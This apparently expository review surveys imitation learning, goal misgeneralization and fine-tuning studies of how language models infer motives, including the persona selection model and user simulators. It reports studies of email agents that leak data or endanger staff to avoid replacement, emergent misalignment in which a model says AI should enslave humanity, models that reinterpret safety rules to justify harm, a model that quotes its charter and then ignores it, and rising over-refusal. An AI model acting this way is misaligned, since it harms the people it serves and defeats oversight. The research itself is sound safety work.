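where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each set. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, combined at random, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. Variety within each set therefore weakens the shortcut, and so does sharing viewpoints or tasks between the sets.

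Roles also differ in viewpoint. A learner that had seen workers only from behind the counter and customers only from in front of it might appear to know both roles when it had learned only which side it was on. If the manager then sent it out front to wipe the tables, it would act like a customer and order coffee.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call such failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They note that some researchers blame the change in situations rather than confusion about causes. In practice, both explanations often lead to the same labor-intensive remedy of letting the learner act and having an expert correct it.

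Guo and colleagues also prove that no amount of data fixes one version of the problem. A human operator takes over when a robot is about to make a mistake, and a small network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the robot's planned action. If the robot planned to move 5 mm and the operator moved 7 mm, the correction is 2 mm. A network given the planned 5 mm can predict the operator's whole 7 mm movement from the scene and subtract the 5 mm. It is then cloning the operator from scratch and not using what the robot had already learned. Guo and colleagues therefore hid the planned action from the network. With two hours of human data, their system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

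### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

An agent trained on rewards can fail without losing any skill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents had no demonstrator to misunderstand, and the reward was exactly what the designers intended: 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

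The agent's behaviour in training was consistent with the goal of getting the coin, reaching the wall next to it or going right. To separate the last two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the actor, the part of the agent that chose its moves, had apparently learned to go right. But the critic, the part that predicted reward, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. Even a small network playing a simple game may therefore not have a single goal.

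Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a mistaken goal from a breakdown. They calculated whether an agent's path was more likely to come from heading for a target or from following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the wrong target had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck. Like Verma and Rao's maze agent, the method needs a list of possible targets in advance.

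In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Similarly, someone who learned café work during a milk shortage might keep hoarding milk after the shortage ended.

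#### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, agents were much better at going for the coin when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Other tasks need more training examples that separate the intended goal from a wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to look for the cheese only when about 10% of the training mazes had it somewhere else. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough. If a mouse with a wrong goal loses at most 1 point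 in a maze, and only 1% of mazes expose that goal, it loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training may end before it corrects such a small loss.

The researchers instead trained the agent more often on mazes where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly in mazes where the cheese has moved, so it gets more of those mazes. An ideal version of this method provably prevents the problem. In practice, the method worked for the corner maze when only 1% of the original mazes were unusual, and the most advanced version worked at every proportion above zero that they tried. However, that version was given the best possible score for each maze. When it estimated those scores in the keys-and-chests task, it did worse than ordinary training.

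The training method also has to be able to produce revealing situations. An agent trained in a single role never encounters the other role's situations, so no method of choosing among its existing experiences can supply them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their method could still work when training started with no revealing mazes, if it could alter ordinary mazes into revealing ones. The equivalent for roles would be to have the agent sometimes play the other side.

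A learner can also learn to follow the demonstrator instead of pursuing the goal. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) put a learner and a teacher in a two-room maze with a goal in one of eight corners. The teacher always knew which corner it was, but in one version the learner did not. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for imitating, but it could learn to use the teacher's movements as a clue. Following the teacher and going to the goal lead to the same corner in this maze, so testing which one a learner had learned would require a teacher with a different goal.

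### Practising one side of a marble game

In these experiments, the agent kept the same role while its surroundings changed. Kovač and colleagues changed the role, using an artificial version of the test that Fletcher and colleagues gave to children and chimpanzees.

The agent shared a simulated room with a scripted partner, a program that followed fixed rules. A fence divided the room, and the players could see over it but not cross it. One player, the passer, had to push a marble to the right-hand side. The other, the receiver, then had to redirect it into a machine, which made an apple appear for each player. The agent earned a reward for eating its apple, and a smaller one if it took longer.

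The researchers first trained an agent as the receiver, then retrained it as the passer and measured how quickly it learned. If playing the receiver had taught it something about the passer's role, it should have learned that role faster than it would have from scratch.

The children in the original test may have had an advantage only because they already knew the apparatus. To rule that out, Kovač and colleagues trained a control agent to do the same task alone. The marble started on the right-hand side, and the agent only had to push it into the machine. It learned everything about the equipment that the receiver did, but nothing about passing.

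They ran the comparison twice. The second time, both agents also practised both roles of six other cooperative tasks. In one of these tasks, one player holds a door open with a lever while the other goes through.

| Training before the switch | Result when learning to pass |
|---|---|
| Receiver, with a partner | Slightly slower than its control |
| Same push, alone (control) | Slightly faster |
| Receiver, plus both roles of six other tasks | No significant difference from its control |
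| Same push, alone, plus both roles of six other tasks (control) | No significant difference |

Practising with a partner was therefore a slight handicap. The researchers attribute this to the receiver having learned to wait for the marble, whereas the control agent had always pushed it straight away. A passer also has to push straight away, so the control agent's habits suited the new role better. Practice on the other tasks removed the handicap but gave the agent no advantage.

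Kovač and colleagues conclude that the agent learned nothing useful about its partner's role. The first comparison alone can't establish this, because the habit of waiting might have hidden a small benefit. The second makes their conclusion more plausible, because the agent no longer had that handicap and still showed no benefit. But each condition had only nine training runs, so a small effect could have been missed. It would also help to know whether the former receiver, in its first few games as a passer, stood waiting for a marble that only it could push. That would be direct evidence that the habit of waiting held it back.

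Learning speed is even weaker evidence of an agent's goals. Both roles rewarded the agent with its own apple, so an agent that wanted apples already had the right goal when it switched roles, and waiting for the marble was a habit that had once served that goal. An agent might relearn a role slowly because it has the wrong goal, because it has the right goal but unhelpful habits, or because it never understood what its partner was doing, and its learning curve could look the same in each case.

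The result also comes from a limited kind of learner. In another test by the same researchers, an agent learned to find apples by following a pointing gesture. It succeeded 95% of the time with the kinds of object it had trained on, but 45% of the time when the partner pointed at one of two doors, which is no better than guessing. An agent that can't transfer the meaning of pointing from a box to a door is unlikely to work out a whole role from the other side of a fence.

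### Swapping roles with a robot

Switching roles worked better when the other player was a person. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) borrowed a method from human teams, whose members sometimes practise each other's jobs. In their task, a person placed screws and a robot drilled them in. Some people preferred to place all the screws before any drilling started, while others wanted the robot to drill each one as soon as it was placed.

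In the first phase of each round, the person and the robot did their normal jobs, and the robot learned the person's policy by updating its expectations about what they would do next. Then they swapped roles, and the person did the drilling. This showed the robot how the person would like its job done, and the robot updated the reward function for its own role to match.

Of the 36 participants, some cross-trained with the robot, and the others trained it by telling it whether each action was good or bad. In the cross-trained teams, the person and the robot spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time idle. Cross-trained participants also reported more trust in the robot.

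These measures show how smoothly a team works, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing places. A robot in the cross-training group saw a person do its job, while a robot in the other group got only praise and criticism. A demonstration carries much more information than a verdict of good or bad, so some of the improvement may have come from watching an expert rather than from placing screws. A third group, in which the robot watched someone drill but never placed screws itself, could have tested this.

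In the swap, the person who took over the drill showed the robot what they wanted from it. This was an advantage over the marble game, where the agent's partner followed a script and had no preferences to reveal. But the person and the robot still shared the goal of producing the same finished piece of work, whereas a buyer and a seller have different goals.

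## Fine-tuning experiments on what language models infer from demonstrations

The agents in CoinRun and the marble game began training with no information about coins or marbles. A language model is first trained on text about most activities, so it may already associate a behaviour with the kinds of people who behave that way and their reasons. These associations could supply the prior assumptions a learner needs when several goals fit the same behaviour. Researchers test this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. They vary the examples or the text the model is trained on beforehand, then ask it about things the examples didn't cover.

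### The same cheeses for different reasons

Suppose a model trains on conversations in which the Assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and makes similar choices. Those choices would fit a preference for affordable things, for American things, or for just those cheeses.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this ambiguity to find out whether reading can settle what demonstrations leave open. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, one because they are affordable and the other because they are American. The experiment then went as follows:

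1. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each spec, and trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on each collection. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the original training on text and the fine-tuning.
2. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations about cheese.
3. They tested both copies on subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

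The model copy fine-tuned on text about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the one fine-tuned on text about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese conversations were identical, so they can't explain the difference. The documents might explain all of it, since a model that reads a lot about a pro-American AI could become pro-American without training on the cheese conversations. To test this, the researchers trained more models on the documents and then on general instruction-following data that left out the cheese preferences. These models moved less towards the value in their spec than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The cheese choices apparently got the models to act on a value they had read about. The result held across four training runs with different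 random seeds.

However, the documents stated the value in words, so the models did not have to infer it from the choices alone. They were more like an apprentice who reads the café's staff manual before watching the worker remake a drink. An apprentice who has read that complaints cost money will see the remade drink as a way to save money, while one who has read that everyone should leave happy will see it as kindness.

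### Agents that find out they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers from the emails that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges without emails or tools, so the test was very different from the training.

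The table shows how often two models from the Qwen family acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining made a much bigger difference to Qwen2.5 than to the newer Qwen3. It also mattered less as the number of fine-tuning conversations grew from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 took close to zero harmful actions with or without midtraining, so the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods. Midtraining's clearest advantage was that it reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. The midtrained Qwen2.5 did as well as a Qwen2.5 without midtraining that was fine-tuned on about 40 times as many conversations.

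#### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues tested whether reasons help only because they make a spec longer and more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many subrules until it was as long as the spec with explanations. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful actions, but the explanations were better at reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

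| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A café might have a rule against replacing drinks after ten minutes. If a customer finds a hair at the bottom of the cup after that, a worker who knows only the rule could use it to refuse a replacement. Refusing is harder to justify if the worker knows that the rule exists to stop people from claiming a second drink after enjoying the first.

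Reasons may not protect a rule once later training rewards breaking it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution. All three constitutions had the same five rules, including a preference for certain cheeses. One gave no reasons, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a pro-American value. The models learned these reasons, since when two of them were asked to explain a choice, one cited its constitution and the other cited outcomes for America. The researchers then rewarded all three models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and all three learned to do so at similar rates.

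The two results are compatible, because nobody rewarded Li and colleagues' models for breaking their rules. The last constitution also gave a strange reason for avoiding harm, which was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is not why most people would refuse to help someone make a weapon, and a more convincing reason might have held up better.

### A few clear examples against a lot of reading

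In the cheese experiment, every demonstration fitted both motives, but real training data will probably include some examples that point to a motive the developer doesn't want. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such examples matter.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk's charter sets out which crew should get each voyage, mainly by favouring qualified crews that have had less work, and includes nothing about price. A clerk who wanted profit would choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model on text about clerks who follow the charter and another on text about clerks who maximise profit, using 190 million tokens for each. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In another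 version, they replaced 164 of these assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk clearly followed the other motive.

| What the model had read about | Followed that motive after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Clerks who maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The 90% and 92% results confirm Li and colleagues' main finding in a new setting. The right-hand column is what one might expect from a learner that weighs evidence sensibly. Thousands of ambiguous examples give no evidence of the clerk's motive, so the reading determines which motive the model infers. When the clerk passes over the fair crew for a cheaper one 164 times, though, the model has considerable evidence of the motive. In CoinRun, too, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what agents pursued, although those levels taught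 the goal the designers wanted. Here the unusual examples could just as well be mistakes in the data, and the model would learn from them anyway.

The changed motive was also hard to detect by asking the model. The model that had read about the charter could recall the charter's rules, and it endorsed them in conversation about equally often whether or not its training included the contrary examples. But when its training included those examples, it usually chose the cheapest crew.

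Reading about the charter was not a good substitute for demonstrations either. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The kind of training also mattered. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments and let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

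Most of these results come from one training run per condition in one small invented world. The researchers also think AI companies may have better methods than the ones they tried.

#### Trying it on Gemini

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described an attempt to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of good traits. The team used both midtraining documents and fine-tuning conversations, and tested the model in situations unlike either. In one test, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client who tried to get it to agree with a delusion. Fine-tuning improved results on all the safety tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning, but the team needed many weeks to get it to work, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities.

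The early midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation, while the fine-tuned models sometimes showed a trait everywhere. To teach Gemini to act with an appropriate degree of independence, the team wrote conversations in which the Assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

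Each of those conversations was reasonable by itself, but every request in them was unclear, so "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fitted the data equally well. The agent that kept collecting useless keys had the same kind of training, in which every key had been worth having. The Gemini example also shows that training on a great deal of text doesn't guarantee a sensible inference, since a model that understood why the Assistant was asking questions would not have asked one about 1+1.

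### From insecure code to a whole character

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the model which motive to connect with the behaviour, but Betley and colleagues (2025) gave it only the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the Assistant wrote code with security flaws without being asked to and without warning the user. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models.

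*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control groups. One model trained on secure code written in response to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

| What the user asked for | What the Assistant wrote | Broad misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
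| Ordinary code | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for a good reason | Insecure code | No |

The bottom row is the most informative because the Assistant's code was the same as in the top row, so the code alone can't have caused the misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggest that a request for insecure code explains the Assistant's behaviour without implying bad intentions. Gergely and colleagues made a similar suggestion about infants, who copied an adult's odd use of her forehead less often when her hands were full. But the evidence for this kind of reasoning is stronger in the language model's case, because the control changed only the request.

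A model can pick up a harmless character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. The bird names are relevant to the number of states only because someone who uses them may be living in the nineteenth century.

#### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

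Developers can use the control with the teacher's request as a training method. In inoculation prompting, they change the training prompts so that the user explicitly requests the bad behaviour, then leave out the request when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code that passes the supplied tests but fails on any other input. If the training data contain such code, the prompt asks for it. In four settings, the method reduced how much of the bad behaviour the model learned, without much loss of the skills the researchers wanted it to learn.

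A prompt also worked better if it strongly produced the bad behaviour before any training. Two explanations predict this result. One is that the request explains the behaviour away, because an act that any obedient assistant would perform is little evidence about this one. The simpler explanation is that training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so if the prompt already makes the model write the bad code, there is little left to learn from the example.

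Inoculation can leave some misalignment that appears when questions resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the teacher's request on GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added a remark about preparing materials for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of the answers were misaligned.

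In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Despite the good examples in the training data, the model had still learned the bad character, along with when to produce it.

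### Whether good conduct spreads as widely

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good conduct can spread to everything a model does, as a narrow kind of misconduct can. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and rewarded the model for showing those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data only.

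The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes. Its average improvement across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

In a stricter version, all the extra conversations were about health. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Another control used the original conversations but rewarded the model for being generally helpful and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The reward therefore mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

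A model can also look better behaved by refusing more often. The new model refused in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the other model, and refused 23.9% of the safety tests' questions, compared with 13.2%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions both models had answered.

Good conduct clearly spread, but this was an easier test than the one with insecure code. The health conversations rewarded a broad set of traits within a single subject, whereas writing insecure code is a single kind of act. A model that learns to be honest about medicine and is then honest about programming has applied the same trait to a new subject, which is a much smaller change than going from writing insecure code to saying that AI should enslave humanity. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overlap heavily with the traits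 they trained.

A closer match would be an experiment that trains a model on one small good act, such as labelling every change in a program, and tests whether the model becomes kinder. The model trained on secure code nearly provides this test, but the original GPT-4o had given no misaligned answers to the questions, so the secure-code model could not have done better on them.

The good traits also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, a general alignment score fell by 0.08 for the model with the extra conversations and by 0.36 for an earlier model. But the earlier model had not been through any of this reinforcement learning, and the researchers say that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

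### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer their persona selection model as an explanation of these results. They hypothesize that training a language model on a reply to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In their account, training changes how much weight the language model gives each character in its picture of the Assistant.

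Marks and colleagues name several people who had the idea before them. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus discussed language models as simulating agents or characters in 2022. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we can understand what a chatbot does as role-play, which lets us describe the character in ordinary psychological terms without assuming that the underlying model has the same beliefs and wishes. Marks and colleagues add a name for the idea, a clear statement of it and a survey of the evidence.

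#### A worked example

In its strongest form, the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. For each character,

P(character | act) ∝ P(act | character) × P(character)

so a character gains weight if it was more likely than the others to do what the training example shows. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the Assistant could be competent and honest, careless, or malicious, with starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If nobody asks for insecure code, the honest character writes it 2% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 60%.

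After one example, the three products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.051, gives the new probabilities. Each further example requires the same calculation.

| Character | At the start | After 1 example | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 35% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 53% | 53% | 1% |
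| Malicious | 1% | 12% | 47% | 99% |

Carelessness best explains one mistake, but a careless programmer sometimes writes secure code by accident, so a long run of insecure code with no exceptions makes malice more likely. The request also matters. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might write it 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies all three starting probabilities by 0.9, which cancels, so they stay at 90%, 9% and 1% however many examples there are.

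The same reasoning applies to the cheese experiment. Midtraining raised the starting probability of either an Assistant that values affordability or one that values America. The cheese conversations then ruled out characters with other tastes in cheese but did not distinguish between these two.

Taken literally, though, the calculation implies that the real fine-tuning, which used far more than ten examples, should almost certainly have made the Assistant malicious. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about 20% of the questions. A malicious character might behave well most of the time to avoid being caught, training might move a model only part of the way toward such a character, or the model might have learned to be malicious mainly when writing code. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning as pure updating is somewhat too strong, and their hypothesis predicts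 the direction of a change better than its size.

#### Other behaviour that fits

If training examples work as evidence about the Assistant, plain statements about it should work too. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training data contained no replies from Pangolin to copy, so behavioural cloning can't explain this result.

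Other evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the Assistant draws on human characters, but nearly everyone who writes about sugar cravings uses phrases like these, so a model could repeat them without representing who is speaking. OpenAI's o3 provides a stronger example, because it sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. People rarely mention their laptop when answering a question about code, and the claim makes sense only for a speaker who owns one.

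### Rival explanations and awkward evidence

*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) gives a different explanation. Fine-tuning on almost anything unusual might wear away the model's earlier safety training, and the model would then behave worse without having inferred a malicious character.

Erosion may well explain part of the effect, since a safety-trained model has more room to get worse than to get better. But it doesn't easily explain the control in which the user asks for insecure code. That model trained on the same flawed programs, so its safety training should have eroded about as much. Erosion also doesn't explain why a model that learned old bird names should start answering as if it were the nineteenth century, or why rewarding honesty about health should reduce cheating in code. The persona selection model explains all of these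 cases with one idea. Researchers have also looked for the characters directly in models' internal activity, which is a separate kind of evidence.

Conditional misalignment is harder to explain in terms of a single character, because it would be strange for one person to poison only fish recipes and turn hostile only when someone mentions a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", and that the prompt determines which one appears. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any pattern of behaviour will fit if a model can have a different character for every context.

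Some of the cues don't make sense as evidence about a character either. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions that asked for an unusual format. The resulting model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for this format. The researchers inoculated other copies by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." during training. Most of these copies gave that name nearly every time when the instruction was present and hardly ever otherwise.

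This fits well, because the instruction explains the strange answers. But the copies also called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate when the instruction said never to adopt unexpected characters, which would have made them less likely to do so if they had understood it. They were apparently responding to the words the two instructions share, although the results varied a great deal between training runs.

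The clerk that praised the charter and then picked the cheapest crew is similarly hard to interpret. Training may have selected a hypocrite, or it may have changed how the model assigns crews without changing how it talks. In the second case, the talk and the choices don't come from a single character with one set of aims.

Marks and colleagues discuss other behaviour that no human character would show. AI assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found meaningless strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. The proposed explanation is that a model, like an author, can fail to write a character well, just as someone who doesn't know at what temperature water boils can't write a convincing chemist. This is plausible for the arithmetic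 mistakes, since the model may not know the answer. It works less well as a general defence, because one could dismiss any unwelcome result as bad writing.

#### Goals that belong to no character

A model might also pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice is never asked, but the user is still deceived. Predicting this model's behaviour would require knowing how it chooses between characters as well as what each of them is like.

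Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the hypothesis explains. At one extreme, the underlying model could have goals of its own, and the Assistant could be only a mask. At the other, the model could run the characters as an operating system runs programs, with no goals of its own. They expect models to reuse characters they already know, because this is an easy way to do what post-training rewards, but they think much more post-training could make the hypothesis less accurate.

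In an experiment on text outside the Assistant's replies, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. The Assistant would have to work out a probability with dice if the coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The base model, which had not yet learned to play the Assistant, typically gave the two results about equal probability.

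The model was writing the user's words, and a user can't control how a coin lands, but the result was usually the one that suited the Assistant. The underlying model may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into every character the model writes, in which case a model playing a customer could give the customer the Assistant's preferences.

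## Tests of assistant models playing the other side of a conversation

An assistant model is trained to play only one side of a conversation, but developers often ask it to play the user. They need long conversations to test and train assistants, and real people are slow and expensive. Researchers call the model that replaces these people a user simulator. It is usually an ordinary assistant model told to behave like a user.

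A model playing a café customer who wants a cheap latte can fail in several ways. It might try to help the barista instead of trying to get the latte, which is a failure of goal. It might order in the tone of a staff manual, which is a failure of style. It might mention that the oat milk has run out, although only the staff know that, which is a failure of knowledge. Or it might play the customer well for ten minutes and then lose track of which speaker it is, which is a failure of memory. Any of these failures can produce the same odd sentence, but they need different remedies.

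### Staying on the user's side

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared assistants that were only prompted to play users with models trained for the role. The trained models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, have about one and eight billion parameters. They learned from 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. They also learned to signal the end of the conversation. The assistants were prompted to reveal their request gradually, keep their messages short and make occasional typos.

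Three of the tests bear directly on the role:

- The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A user who then offered an answer had left the role.
- The simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a different topic. A user who accepted the suggestion had given up its original goal.
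- The simulated user read a real conversation and had to end it where the real person had stopped writing.

Each of the first two tests used 2,000 questions. The score for endings, known as F1, is high only if a simulator catches most of the real endings and rarely stops too early.

| Measure | Llama 1B assistant | Llama 8B assistant | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the answering to the assistant | 78% | 63% | 80% | 39% | 94% |
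| Kept to its original question | 55% | 78% | 89% | 71% | 95% |
| Ended conversations at the right point (F1, out of 100) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Variety of words in opening messages | 81% | 81% | 66% | 74% | 95% |
| Words copied from the summary of its goal | 16% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 3.3% | 80% |

The assistant models reverted to answering instead of playing the user in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations. UserLM-1b and an earlier model trained on users' turns stayed in the user role more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o mini rarely ended a conversation, but it was usually right when it did.

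The results also show that a model can keep to a user's goal without sounding like a user. GPT-4o mini kept to its question 89% of the time, yet the detector rated its messages as almost certainly machine-written.

The test of answering may be too strict, and Naous and colleagues give no human score to compare against. A person asked for the answer might well guess, but a user who replied "is it the beast?" would have failed under the scoring rule. The gap between GPT-4o and the trained models is too large for strictness alone to explain, but 100% may not be the right target.

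The researchers then had GPT-4o solve maths and programming tasks for different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They take the lower figure as a more realistic estimate. However, UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the task. The researchers also had to stop it from ending conversations and reject its messages of more than 25 words. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because the assistant never received the full task.

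### Predicting users' words

Naous and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted what real users wrote. Their measure, perplexity, is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | everything before *x*ᵢ))

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th of *N* tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. The figures below are for a collection of conversations that none of the UserLM training used.

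| Starting model | Before training on users' turns | After training on users' turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1B base model | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| 1B assistant | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| 8B base model | 40.9 | 7.4 |
| 8B assistant | 36.3 | 27.3 |

Before the extra training, the base models predicted users' words worse than the assistants did, which is surprising because base models learn from text by people in every role. One possible reason is that the base models had not been trained on the chat format, with labelled turns and a summary of the user's goal at the top, while the assistants had seen users' messages in that format throughout post-training. However, *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, finds that base models predict human messages better than assistants do across several collections of conversations, so the comparison probably depends on how researchers present the task.

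The right-hand column matters more for role switches. The same training cut the 8B base model's perplexity by more than four fifths but the 8B assistant's by only a quarter. Earlier training in one role had apparently made the other harder to learn.

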